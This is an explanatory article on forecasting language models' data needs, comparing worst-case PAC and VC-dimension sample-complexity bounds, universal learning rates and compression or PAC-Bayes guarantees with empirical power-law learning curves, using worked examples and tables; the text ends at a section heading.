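# Forecasting the data needs of frontier language models: PAC sample complexity bounds and empirical power-law learning curves

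## What it means to forecast how much text a model needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquires most of its abilities by predicting text. In a stage called pretraining, its developers give it a body of text, trillions of words for the biggest models, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next words well. Pretraining takes a great deal of computing on expensive hardware, and good text also costs money, so developers would like to know in advance how well a model will perform after training on a given amount of text.

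Researchers approach the question of how much text a model needs in two ways. Learning theorists, who work in a branch of theoretical computer science, prove that a certain number of examples is enough. Practitioners train a series of smaller models on different amounts of text, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Both methods give a count of examples or tokens, so it is easy to quote one kind of count as if it were the other.

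### Tokens, loss and the loss floor

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, either a word or part of one. After the words "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris" and much less to each of the others. The penalty for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris", the penalty is 0.11. If the model had assigned "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty would be 4.6.

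A model's pretraining loss, L, is its average penalty over a large amount of text that it did not see in training. Researchers measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and some papers call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 0.14.

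The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "My sister's name is", even someone with perfect knowledge of English could not rule out hundreds of names. The loss floor, E, is the loss that no amount of data or model size would remove, and the excess loss, L − E, is how far the loss L is above that floor. Nobody observes E directly, so researchers usually estimate it as one of the constants in a fitted curve.

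*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) follows standard learning theory in dividing excess loss into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the best possible predictor, and more text does not reduce it. Estimation error arises because the model has seen only a sample of the language, and it shrinks as the sample grows. So as a model of fixed size is trained on more text, its loss levels off somewhere above E.

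### Learning curves and power laws

A learning curve plots the loss on unseen text against the amount of training text, D. Each point is a separate model trained with the same architecture, optimizer, data mixture and settings. Many engineers also use the name for a plot of loss against training steps during a single run, which Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call a "training curve". Their strict definition of a learning curve averages the loss over many random training sets of each size, since any one set may be unrepresentative.

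The idea is older than computers. Novikov's history includes the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. A constant fractional cut per doubling is the signature of a power law. For a language model the corresponding formula is

L(D) = E + A·D^(−b)

where A and b are positive constants and b is the data exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the excess loss against D is then a straight line with slope −b.

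The formula also gives the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. Suppose that r times as much text halves the excess loss. Then A·(rD)^(−b) = ½·A·D^(−b). A and D cancel, leaving r^(−b) = ½, so r = 2^(1/b). With b = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times as much text.

| Data exponent b | Text needed to halve the excess loss | Cut in excess loss from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|
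| 1.0 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29% |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 19% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7% |

Most of the exponents that researchers have measured for language models fall in the lower rows, where a small error in b greatly changes the forecast. Using 0.2 instead of 0.3 raises it from 10 times as much text to 32 times as much.

A wrong floor similarly distorts the forecast. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, its developers want 1.9, and b = 0.3. If the floor is 1.6, the excess loss has to fall from 0.4 to 0.3, which takes about 2.6 times as much text. If the floor is 1.8, the excess has to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, which takes about ten times as much.

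All this assumes that the curve is a power law, which is an empirical question. Viering and Loog reviewed the studies that had compared formulas. One study trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of them, and among those an exponential fitted best on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. For deep neural networks the evidence pointed towards power laws, but Viering and Loog called the power law only "a good candidate" because the studies had seldom tried other formulas.

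### Learning that is probably approximately correct

The theorems start from a different question. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of concept a machine could learn in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. The theory that grew out of this is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

In the PAC setting, a learner sees m examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution and picks a rule, usually from a class fixed beforehand. The class might be all the functions that a particular network can compute as its parameters vary. A PAC bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the chosen rule is within ε of the target. The sample complexity, m(ε, δ), is the smallest number of examples for which such a guarantee holds. It depends on ε, δ and the class of rules, but not on the distribution.

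Shalev-Shwartz's lecture course *Introduction to Machine Learning*, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives short arguments that neither ε nor δ can be zero. If a situation turns up once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of missing it, and the learner then has no way of knowing the right answer to it. This is why the learner can be only "approximately" correct, with ε above zero. The sample is also random, so there is always a tiny chance that it consists of the same example over and over. Learning therefore succeeds only "probably", and δ must be above zero too.

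In the realizable case, some rule in the class is perfect, and the learner's error must come within ε of zero. In the agnostic case, there may be no perfect rule, and the learner's error only has to come within ε of that of the best rule in the class. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes this as shifting the goalposts. Language modelling is agnostic, since no model predicts text perfectly. Here ε measures only the estimation error, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still have a loss far above E if every rule in the class is poor.

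The agnostic case requires many more examples than the realizable one. For a class with a finite number of rules, |H|, *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples suffice in the realizable case and 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² in the agnostic one. With a million rules and with ε and δ both at 0.01, these bounds are about 1,840 and 382,000 examples. When a perfect rule exists, the learner can eliminate any other rule after a single mistake. When none exists, the learner has to compare rules that all make mistakes at slightly different rates, so it needs precise estimates of those rates.

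PAC bounds assume that examples are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a document depend heavily on each other. Anyone who applies such a bound to running text must first decide what counts as one example.

### VC dimension

Most interesting classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting the rules doesn't help. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) supplied a measure to use instead, the VC dimension. For a class of yes-or-no rules, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

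The University of Toronto lecture slide *An example of VC dimension* uses the usual illustration, a straight line that divides the points of a plane into two groups. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled plus or minus in eight ways, and for each of them some line separates the pluses from the minuses. No arrangement of four points allows this for all sixteen labellings. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3.

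If a class can label some set of 2m points in every way, its VC dimension is at least 2m, and the labels of m of those points give the learner no information about the labels of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension, d, is finite, and that the sample complexity then grows roughly as d/ε in the realizable case, up to a logarithmic factor, and as d/ε² in the agnostic case.

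In simple classes, d often equals the number of parameters. Their textbook gives a counterexample, a class of rules built from a sine wave, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. VC dimension is defined for rules that give yes-or-no answers, which a language model does not. Theorists use related dimensions for rules with many possible answers or numerical output.

### Three meanings of "need"

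When people ask how much data a model needs, they may want to know how far the loss would fall if they added tokens and kept the training recipe fixed. The learning curve shows this directly, and its exponent b largely determines how quickly the return on more text diminishes.

A developer with a fixed computing budget also has to decide how to divide it between model size and text. Novikov uses the common estimate that training takes about 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a larger model has to be trained on less text. If the loss has the form E + K·N^(−a) + A·D^(−b), where K and a describe the effect of model size and A and b the effect of text, the best split is the one at which one per cent more text would lower the loss as much as one per cent more parameters. If a and b are equal, N and D should both grow as the square root of the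 budget, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used for DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022, a budget of 10^25 operations is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Training this model on more text would still lower its loss, but using part of the extra computing for a larger model would lower the loss further.

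When a and b are both 0.3, halving the excess loss takes ten times the text and ten times the parameters, and so a hundred times the computation.

Most people who ask how much text a model needs probably want to know how much it takes before the model can do something, such as multiply large numbers or write a working program. Loss is a poor guide to that because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 3 nats to zero, it would have learned to multiply, but this would lower its overall loss by only 0.0003 nats.

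Test scoring can further distort the learning curve. Novikov points out that a pass mark can turn a smoothly flattening curve into an S-shaped one. Similarly, if a task needs 20 correct tokens in a row and each is right independently with probability 0.95, the model succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds 82% of the time. Forecasting ability therefore requires a second curve, from loss to test score, which adds its own errors.

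### A guarantee and a forecast

A PAC bound is a guarantee that holds before any training and for every data distribution, including English text, computer code and contrived distributions, so it has to allow for the worst case. Critics have long objected that real data is rarely the worst case, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) cites experiments from the early 1990s in which practical learning was much faster than PAC theory would suggest.

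Viering and Loog also point out that the worst distribution can change with the number of examples, whereas a learning curve keeps one distribution throughout. The agnostic bound shrinks as m^(−1/2), which looks like a power law with b = 0.5, but a real learner's curve need not have that slope. It only has to stay below the bound. They give the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. When two equally common classes lie far apart, it errs only if every training point came from the wrong class, so its error after n examples is 2^(−n), an exponential decline far faster than any worst-case rate.

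The lower bound of d/ε² examples, up to a constant, means only that some distribution requires that many. It gives no reason to think that web text is such a distribution.

A fitted learning curve is a forecast for one recipe and one mixture of data. It comes with no proof and can be wrong, so it should be judged by its error on runs that nobody has made yet. A close fit to existing runs is weak evidence because a formula with three or four free constants can fit a handful of points. Viering and Loog therefore recommend holding back part of the curve when fitting it. For example, researchers could fit a curve to the losses of models trained on up to a billion tokens and predict the loss at ten billion before training that model.

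A small error in forecasting loss can mean a substantial error in forecasting how much text is needed. If the excess loss is 0.2 nats and b = 0.3, a run whose loss is 0.01 nats higher than forecast needs about 18% more text to make up the difference.

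## What worst-case bounds require of a large transformer

For a language model of current size, PAC bounds require far more text than any developer has. The short proof for a finite hypothesis class shows why the requirement is so large.

### Ruling out every bad rule

Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove the realizable bound as follows. A rule is bad if its true error is at least ε. The chance that one particular bad rule gets all m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). With ε = 0.05 and 100 examples, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.6%.

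The class may contain as many as |H| bad rules, and the chance that at least one of them passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, |H|·e^(−εm). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(|H|/δ)/ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits them all has an error below ε. The sum is an overestimate, often a large one, because nearly identical rules pass and fail on nearly the same samples, but the union bound adds their probabilities of passing as if no two rules ever passed on the same sample.

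In the agnostic case the learner has to compare rules by their error rates on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one rule's measured rate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Summing over the class shows that the chance of any rule being off by that much is at most 2|H|·e^(−2mε²), as in slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Uniform convergence means that every measured rate in the class is close to its true rate at the same time.

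To pick a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best rule's, the learner needs to estimate every rule's error rate to within ε/2, since it may underestimate the error of the rule it picks and overestimate the error of the best one. Substituting ε/2 into the sum gives the agnostic formula from the previous section, m = 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, defines a finite hypothesis class because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. With N parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^(16N) possible models, and ln|H| is about 11N. For a trillion-parameter model, the bound is then about 2.2×10^14 examples at ε = 0.05, even in the easier realizable case. Krishnamurthy (2017, *Lecture 4*) finds this way of counting unsatisfying because it depends on the implementation. The bound would double for the same network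 in 32-bit arithmetic.

### The fundamental theorem and its lower bound

The fundamental theorem of PAC learning is the link between VC dimension and learnability described in the previous section. Its bounds use the VC dimension, d, in place of ln|H|, so the learner needs on the order of d/ε or d/ε² examples. The classical realizable bound had an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed with a specially designed learner.

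By a theorem in notes from the University of British Columbia, a learner with at most d/2 examples faces some realizable distribution on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and labels them by coin flips. The learner sees the labels of at most half of these inputs and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong. Since the error averages at least 1/4 and cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

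Raising the bound from d/2 to order d/ε requires a less even distribution. Nearly all the probability goes to a single input, and a total probability of a few times ε is spread over the others, so most draws give the learner no new information. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the bound for non-quantum learners by counting information. A learner that gets three quarters of d coin-flip labels right must have received at least about 0.19d bits about them, and only the rare draws provide any.

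The agnostic requirement is just as firm, and it does not come only from noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 result that for every d, some class needs order d/ε² examples even when each input has one fixed label.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) settled the cases between the two extremes in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. If the best rule in the class errs with probability q, their learner's error after m examples exceeds q by at most a constant times (√(qd/m) + d/m), ignoring terms in δ. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a language model, q is well above zero, so the square-root term dominates because it shrinks more slowly as m grows.

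A numerical estimate of the sample requirement depends on the constants in the bound. In the main theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues, the constant is 2×10^8. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, gives older textbook formulas with smaller constants. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, these formulas give an agnostic requirement between 1.25d and about 39,000d. Setting all constants to one gives 400d, which is within that range.

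### The VC dimension of a transformer

All of this leaves d to be found. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, found it, up to constants, for an idealized transformer. A transformer is a stack of M layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The context length, T, is the number of tokens that the model reads at once. Yang and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most of order

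M·N·log(TN)

and that for some transformers of that size it is at least of order M·N·log(TN/M). The two differ only inside the logarithm.

The upper bound comes from counting the ways a transformer can label m input sequences as its parameters vary. There are 2^m possible labellings, so a limit on this count also limits the m for which the transformer can produce all of them. The proof relies on the idealized network consisting of switches and simple arithmetic. Its attention is "hard", meaning that each position reads only from the earlier position with the highest score. Its feed-forward units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Once every switch is fixed, the output is a polynomial in the parameters.

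The last step is to count the possible settings. Each setting depends on the sign of a polynomial, and one layer has on the order of mNT³ comparisons between attention scores, plus mNT inputs to ReLUs. By Warren's theorem, k polynomials of degree g in N variables can produce at most 2(2ekg/N)^N patterns of signs, where e ≈ 2.718. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of cases by at most roughly (m·T³·M)^N, so M layers give at most roughly (m·T³·M)^(MN) cases. Setting this total equal to 2^m and taking logarithms gives an m of order MN·log(mTM), which simplifies to MN·log(TN). The cube on T changes only the constant.

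The lower bound comes from a transformer designed to use its context as a lookup table. With T = 100,000, the context has room for all 65,536 patterns of 16 bits. The parameters store addresses in this table, with M addresses packed into the digits of a single number. In each layer, attention reads a bit at the position nearest the current address, and the feed-forward network shifts the digits to expose the next address. Up to a constant, each parameter therefore fixes 16 labels per layer, or 1,600 over 100 layers.

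Packing many addresses into one parameter this way needs unlimited precision. A hundred addresses take about 1,760 bits, and a parameter in a real model usually has 16. Yang and colleagues assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, as VC analyses normally do, and much of the factor M·log(TN) depends on that assumption. With 16-bit parameters, the VC dimension cannot exceed 16N, because there are at most 2^(16N) different models and labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d of them.

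Other assumptions separate the theorem from the models that companies train. The idealized network has no layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language models use, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where a language model gives probabilities. Real attention is a weighted average over positions (a "softmax"). The best upper bound that Yang and colleagues know of for softmax attention grows as a power of T, while their bound for the idealized network grows only as the logarithm of T. With gated ReLUs, a common variant, their method gives an extra factor of M. The theorem also counts a whole sequence as one example, drawn independently of the others.

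The result extends to chain-of-thought learning, in which a model writes T′ tokens of working, ending with its answer, and the training data include the working. A learner that finds a transformer consistent with every step needs order MN·log((T+T′)N)/ε examples, and no method can do substantially better. This is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, and developers pretrain language models the same way. The theorem covers only the realizable case, where some transformer of the given size produces every step exactly.

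In the worst case, a learner gets no more from a long chain than from a short one, even though the long chain has many more tokens. The proof of the lower bound uses chains whose intermediate tokens are the same whatever the right answer is, so the learner gets information only from the final token. In real documents the intermediate tokens are informative, so a bound that counts each document as a single example ignores most of what the documents contain.

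### A trillion parameters

For a model with N = 10^12 parameters, M = 100 layers and a context of T = 10^5 tokens, the VC dimension is 100 × 10^12 × log₂(10^17), or about 5.6×10^15, with constants set to one and logarithms to base 2. Natural logarithms would give 3.9×10^15. For ε = 0.05, the realizable bound is then about 10^17 sequences, and the agnostic bound, which is the relevant one, is about 2×10^18.

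At 20 tokens per parameter, this model would train on 2×10^13 tokens. If every token counted as an independent example, the realizable bound would require about 5,600 times as much text. If only whole sequences count, as in the theorem, the training text contains 200 million examples, and the bound requires more than 500 million times as many.

The finite-class bound is less demanding. With 16 bits per parameter, the agnostic formula limits the gap between training error and true error to √(ln|H|/(2m)), ignoring the δ term. If each of the 20 tokens per parameter is an independent example, this limit is √(11/40), or about 0.53. The bound therefore allows a model that mispredicts half of its training tokens to be wrong every time on new text.

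A larger run doesn't help. If D = 20N, the ratio of VC dimension to training tokens is

M·N·log₂(TN) / (20N) = (M/20)·log₂(TN)

N cancels everywhere except inside the logarithm, where it makes matters slightly worse.

| Parameters, N | Training tokens, D = 20N | VC dimension (M = 100, T = 10^5) | VC dimension divided by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 2×10^10 | 4.7×10^12 | 233 |
| 10^10 | 2×10^11 | 5.0×10^13 | 249 |
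| 10^11 | 2×10^12 | 5.3×10^14 | 266 |
| 10^12 | 2×10^13 | 5.6×10^15 | 282 |

M is 100 throughout the table, but small models usually have fewer layers than large ones, so in practice the ratio climbs faster than the table shows. A bound is informative only when the ratio is well below one, and here it is in the hundreds at every size. A developer who followed the Chinchilla recipe from a billion parameters to a trillion would have a vacuous bound at every step, even as the models steadily improved. The finite-class limit doesn't change with scale, because it depends only on bits per parameter and tokens per parameter.

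Developers can raise the number of training tokens above the VC dimension by training a small model for much longer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. If it has 32 layers and a context of 8,192 tokens, its VC dimension is about 1.2×10^13, slightly less than the number of training tokens. The realizable bound would still permit an error of 78%, and even that guarantee requires treating every token as independent. Lowering the error to 5% would take about 16 times as much text.

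### Why the numbers are so large

These bounds depend only on the network and the number of examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much this limits them. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. One network with 1.65 million parameters classified every training image correctly and, without special measures against overfitting, 86% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again got every training image right, but only 9.8% of the test images, which is chance level.

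A bound that depends only on the network and the number of images must hold for both runs, so it must allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, even though the gap on the real labels was 14. On ImageNet, which has bigger images, a larger network also fitted 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, with a true capacity far below the nominal one. If the reachable part were simple, the network could not have fitted the random labels during training.

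The argument is weaker for language models. Zhang and colleagues' network had 33 parameters per training image, whereas the Chinchilla recipe uses 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on random strings and found that their storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so 20 tokens would carry 312 bits, nearly ninety times what such a model could store per parameter. A language model trained at that ratio could not come close to memorizing random text.

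The VC formula, by comparison, implies a capacity of about 5,600 bits per parameter in the worked example. It also makes capacity per parameter proportional to depth, but Morris and colleagues measured about the same capacity per parameter with one layer as with eight. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised their average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so training made little use of the extra digits that the lookup-table construction depends on. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small transformers. These figures come from particular training runs, and a better training method might store more, so they can't replace the theoretical maximum in a proof.

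If 3.6 bits per parameter were a hard limit, the finite-class formula would allow a gap of √(2.5/40), or 25 percentage points, at 20 independent tokens per parameter. That bound is no longer vacuous, but it is far too loose for planning a training run. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, covered in the next section, tighten it further by using the trained model and its data.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that shrinking the hypothesis class may not be enough. They first examined bounds that replace the number of parameters with measures of weight size. For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits one image at a time, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images. Two well-known bounds of this type rose as m^0.68 because the weights grew with the data, though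 the bounds behaved better with larger batches. A bound that rises with more data can't be used to forecast how much data a model needs. The older parameter-counting bounds do fall with more data, as m^(−1/2).

They then gave an example in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and a very large number that are pure noise. A simple linear classifier, trained by gradient descent, learns the right rule from the informative coordinates but also picks up the noise in its training examples. New inputs have different noise, which has almost no effect on the classifier, so the test error is tiny. But if the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the reversed set was exactly as likely to turn up as the original.

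Uniform convergence requires measured and true error to be close for every rule in the class on nearly every sample, including samples the rule was not trained on. Here, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε, the tightest uniform convergence bound on the gap between the two errors is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network.

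Their theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between measured and true error in both directions. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works when developers add explicit penalties on the weights. Their examples also have far more parameters than data, whereas pretraining usually has more data than parameters. The theorem is a reason for caution about using uniform convergence for language models, but it doesn't prove that every such bound must fail.

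### What the bounds are good for

The theorems still hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a guarantee over all distributions requires a class of limited capacity, but that a learner can do well on a particular distribution without one. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes what a whole learning problem requires from what explains one algorithm's success on one distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues are also sceptical of the popular alternative, that training succeeds because it prefers simple models. They know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of individual models to generalization, as the classical theory has for classes.

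The bounds also have two practical advantages over fitted curves. They can be calculated from N, M and T without trial runs, and they separate the effects of different design choices. At a fixed number of parameters, doubling the number of layers doubles the VC dimension, while lengthening the context from 100,000 tokens to a million adds only about 6%. Before Yang and colleagues' proof, it was unknown whether context length multiplied the other terms or added to them. Still, the bounds describe worst-case capacity, and Morris and colleagues' flat results across depths are a reason not to read them as predictions about real training.

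The lower bound is probably the most informative part for forecasting data needs. No learner can guarantee low error on every distribution with the amount of text that developers use. Their models work anyway, so web text must be much easier to learn from than the worst case. Any forecast below the worst-case number relies on this, and the evidence for it has to come from the text.

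## Guarantees that take the actual data into account

The worst-case numbers are calculated without any information about text. Theorists have tried to include some, either by proving how fast the error falls as the sample grows and the data distribution stays fixed, or by training a model first and calculating a guarantee from its training loss and compressed file size.

### One distribution at a time

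As Viering and Loog pointed out, the worst distribution behind a PAC bound can change as the sample grows. Suppose a situation occurs with probability p, and the learner gets it wrong until it has seen it once. After n examples the expected error is p(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially for any fixed p. With p = 1%, it is 0.37% after 100 examples and 0.00004% after 1,000. But the p that gives the largest error is about 1/n, which is 1% at 100 examples and 0.1% at 1,000, and the error there is about 0.37/n. The worst-case error therefore falls as a power law that no single distribution follows.

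*A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, addresses this objection by letting the constants in the error bound depend on the data distribution, which PAC learning does not allow. A class is universally learnable at a rate R(n) if some learner's expected error is at most C·R(cn) on every realizable distribution, where C and c may differ between distributions. Apart from trivially small classes, the best possible rate for a class is always exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

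Finite classes fall in the exponential group. If a class has a million rules, one of them perfect and the rest wrong at least 1% of the time, then by the union bound the chance that any imperfect rule fits n examples is at most 10^6 × 0.99^n, which is about 0.002 at n = 2,000 and below 10^(−7) at n = 3,000. For the class of rules that answer yes above some threshold on the number line, error falls only as fast as 1/n. For the class of all functions, given any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the learner's error falls no faster than that rate.

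A class's group depends on whether it has an infinite Littlestone tree or an infinite VCL tree. In a Littlestone tree, each branching point is an input, the two branches are its possible labels, and every finite path matches some rule in the class. In a VCL tree, each branching point is a set of inputs, and the sets grow with depth. Some classes have infinite VC dimension, so no learner can PAC-learn them, but they have neither infinite tree and are universally learnable at an exponential rate.

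Language modelling is agnostic, and the theory for that case is new. Hanneke and Moran (2026) found in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the same trees set the boundaries but the rates differ. The rate here is how fast the learner's error approaches that of the best rule in the class.

| Class of yes-or-no rules | Best rate, realizable | Best rate, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
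| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | just short of e^(−n) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | slightly faster than n^(−1/2) |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

A transformer with 16-bit parameters belongs in the first row if it gives yes-or-no answers, so with some learner its error must eventually approach the best achievable error exponentially fast. This exponential decay begins only once there is enough data to distinguish the best of the 2^(16N) parameter settings from those that are nearly as good. The constant c depends on how close those settings are to the best one, which nobody can measure for web text. The power laws that researchers have fitted to language models presumably describe dataset sizes far below the point where any such exponential decay begins.

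The short list of rates also depends on the answers being yes or no. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) describes an earlier result that infinitely many rates are possible in regression with absolute error, where the learner predicts a number and is scored by its distance from the true value. A language model is probably closer to that case, because it outputs probabilities and is scored with a numerical penalty. Universal learning explains why a real curve can be much steeper than a PAC bound, but its rates have unknown constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many tokens a model needs.

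### Paying for a model by the bit

The second route keeps the union bound and spends it differently. In the proof for a finite class, every rule received an equal share, δ/|H|, of the permitted chance of failure. The theorist can instead fix a prior P before seeing the data, which gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Model h then receives the share δ·P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every model at once:

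expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can lie, and m is the number of independent examples. If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| and the formula is the same as the earlier one.

Compression bounds use a prior that favours models with short descriptions. A model that compresses to a file of k bits gets a weight of about 2^(−k), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69k. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far training has moved the learner from its prior.

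Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment does not undermine bounds of this type. Its 50,000 random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorized them can be compressed to fewer bits only by luck.

A language model can give the right token a probability close to zero, so its loss has no upper limit and Δ is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With 1% of the weight on a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 15.4 nats.

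Suppose such a model compresses to a billion bits, and its training text has nine billion tokens that each count as one example. The added term is

15.4 × √(0.69×10^9 / (2 × 9×10^9)) ≈ 3.0 nats

With a training loss of 3.5 nats, the guarantee is 6.5 nats, against 10.8 for guessing. That is loose, but it isn't vacuous.

### The first bounds for working language models

Because tokens are not independent, the first non-vacuous bounds for language models used whole documents as samples, and there are far fewer documents than tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the method required compressing models more than a hundredfold. The compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote ungrammatical text.

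Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count each token as a data point without assuming that tokens are independent. Given the preceding tokens, the difference between a token's penalty and its expected penalty averages zero, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum of these differences is likely to stray from zero. The resulting formula looks like the one above, with m now the number of tokens.

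The trade-off is a narrower guarantee, which covers only the expected loss on next tokens redrawn for contexts from the training text. If that text contains "My sister's name is Anna", the bound covers other names that could have followed "My sister's name is", but not sentences that begin in ways the training text never did. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is meaningful because an approximation of it had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks.

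They then calculated bounds for public models without retraining them, by rounding the parameters to a few bits each and compressing the result. The GPT-2 bounds use OpenWebText, which has nine billion tokens. The bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, with parameters rounded to two bits, use Amber, which has 1.2 trillion tokens. The original figures are in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

| Model | Parameters | Bound on loss (nats) | Loss of a uniform guess (nats) |
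|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 4.4 | 10.4 |

These guarantees apply to models that people used, and they reflect more than word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues applied the same bound to Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few tokens, using stored counts. The best chain had a bound of 7.3 nats, two nats worse than the bound for GPT-2 small.

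The table is a misleading guide to the return on scale, however. Within each family the bound gets worse as the model grows, so a developer who chose by the bound would pick the smallest model, even though the larger LLaMA models had lower loss. The bound worsens because the amount of text is fixed within each family while the model file gets larger.

Newer bounds are not always tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of features active inside the model, on the order of 10,000. For GPT-2 small, the measured loss is 5.1 nats and the bound is 10.3, barely under the 10.8 that guessing would give. For Google's Gemma-2B, the measured loss is 4.5 and the bound is 9.4. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound is vacuous.

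### Letting the text grow with the model

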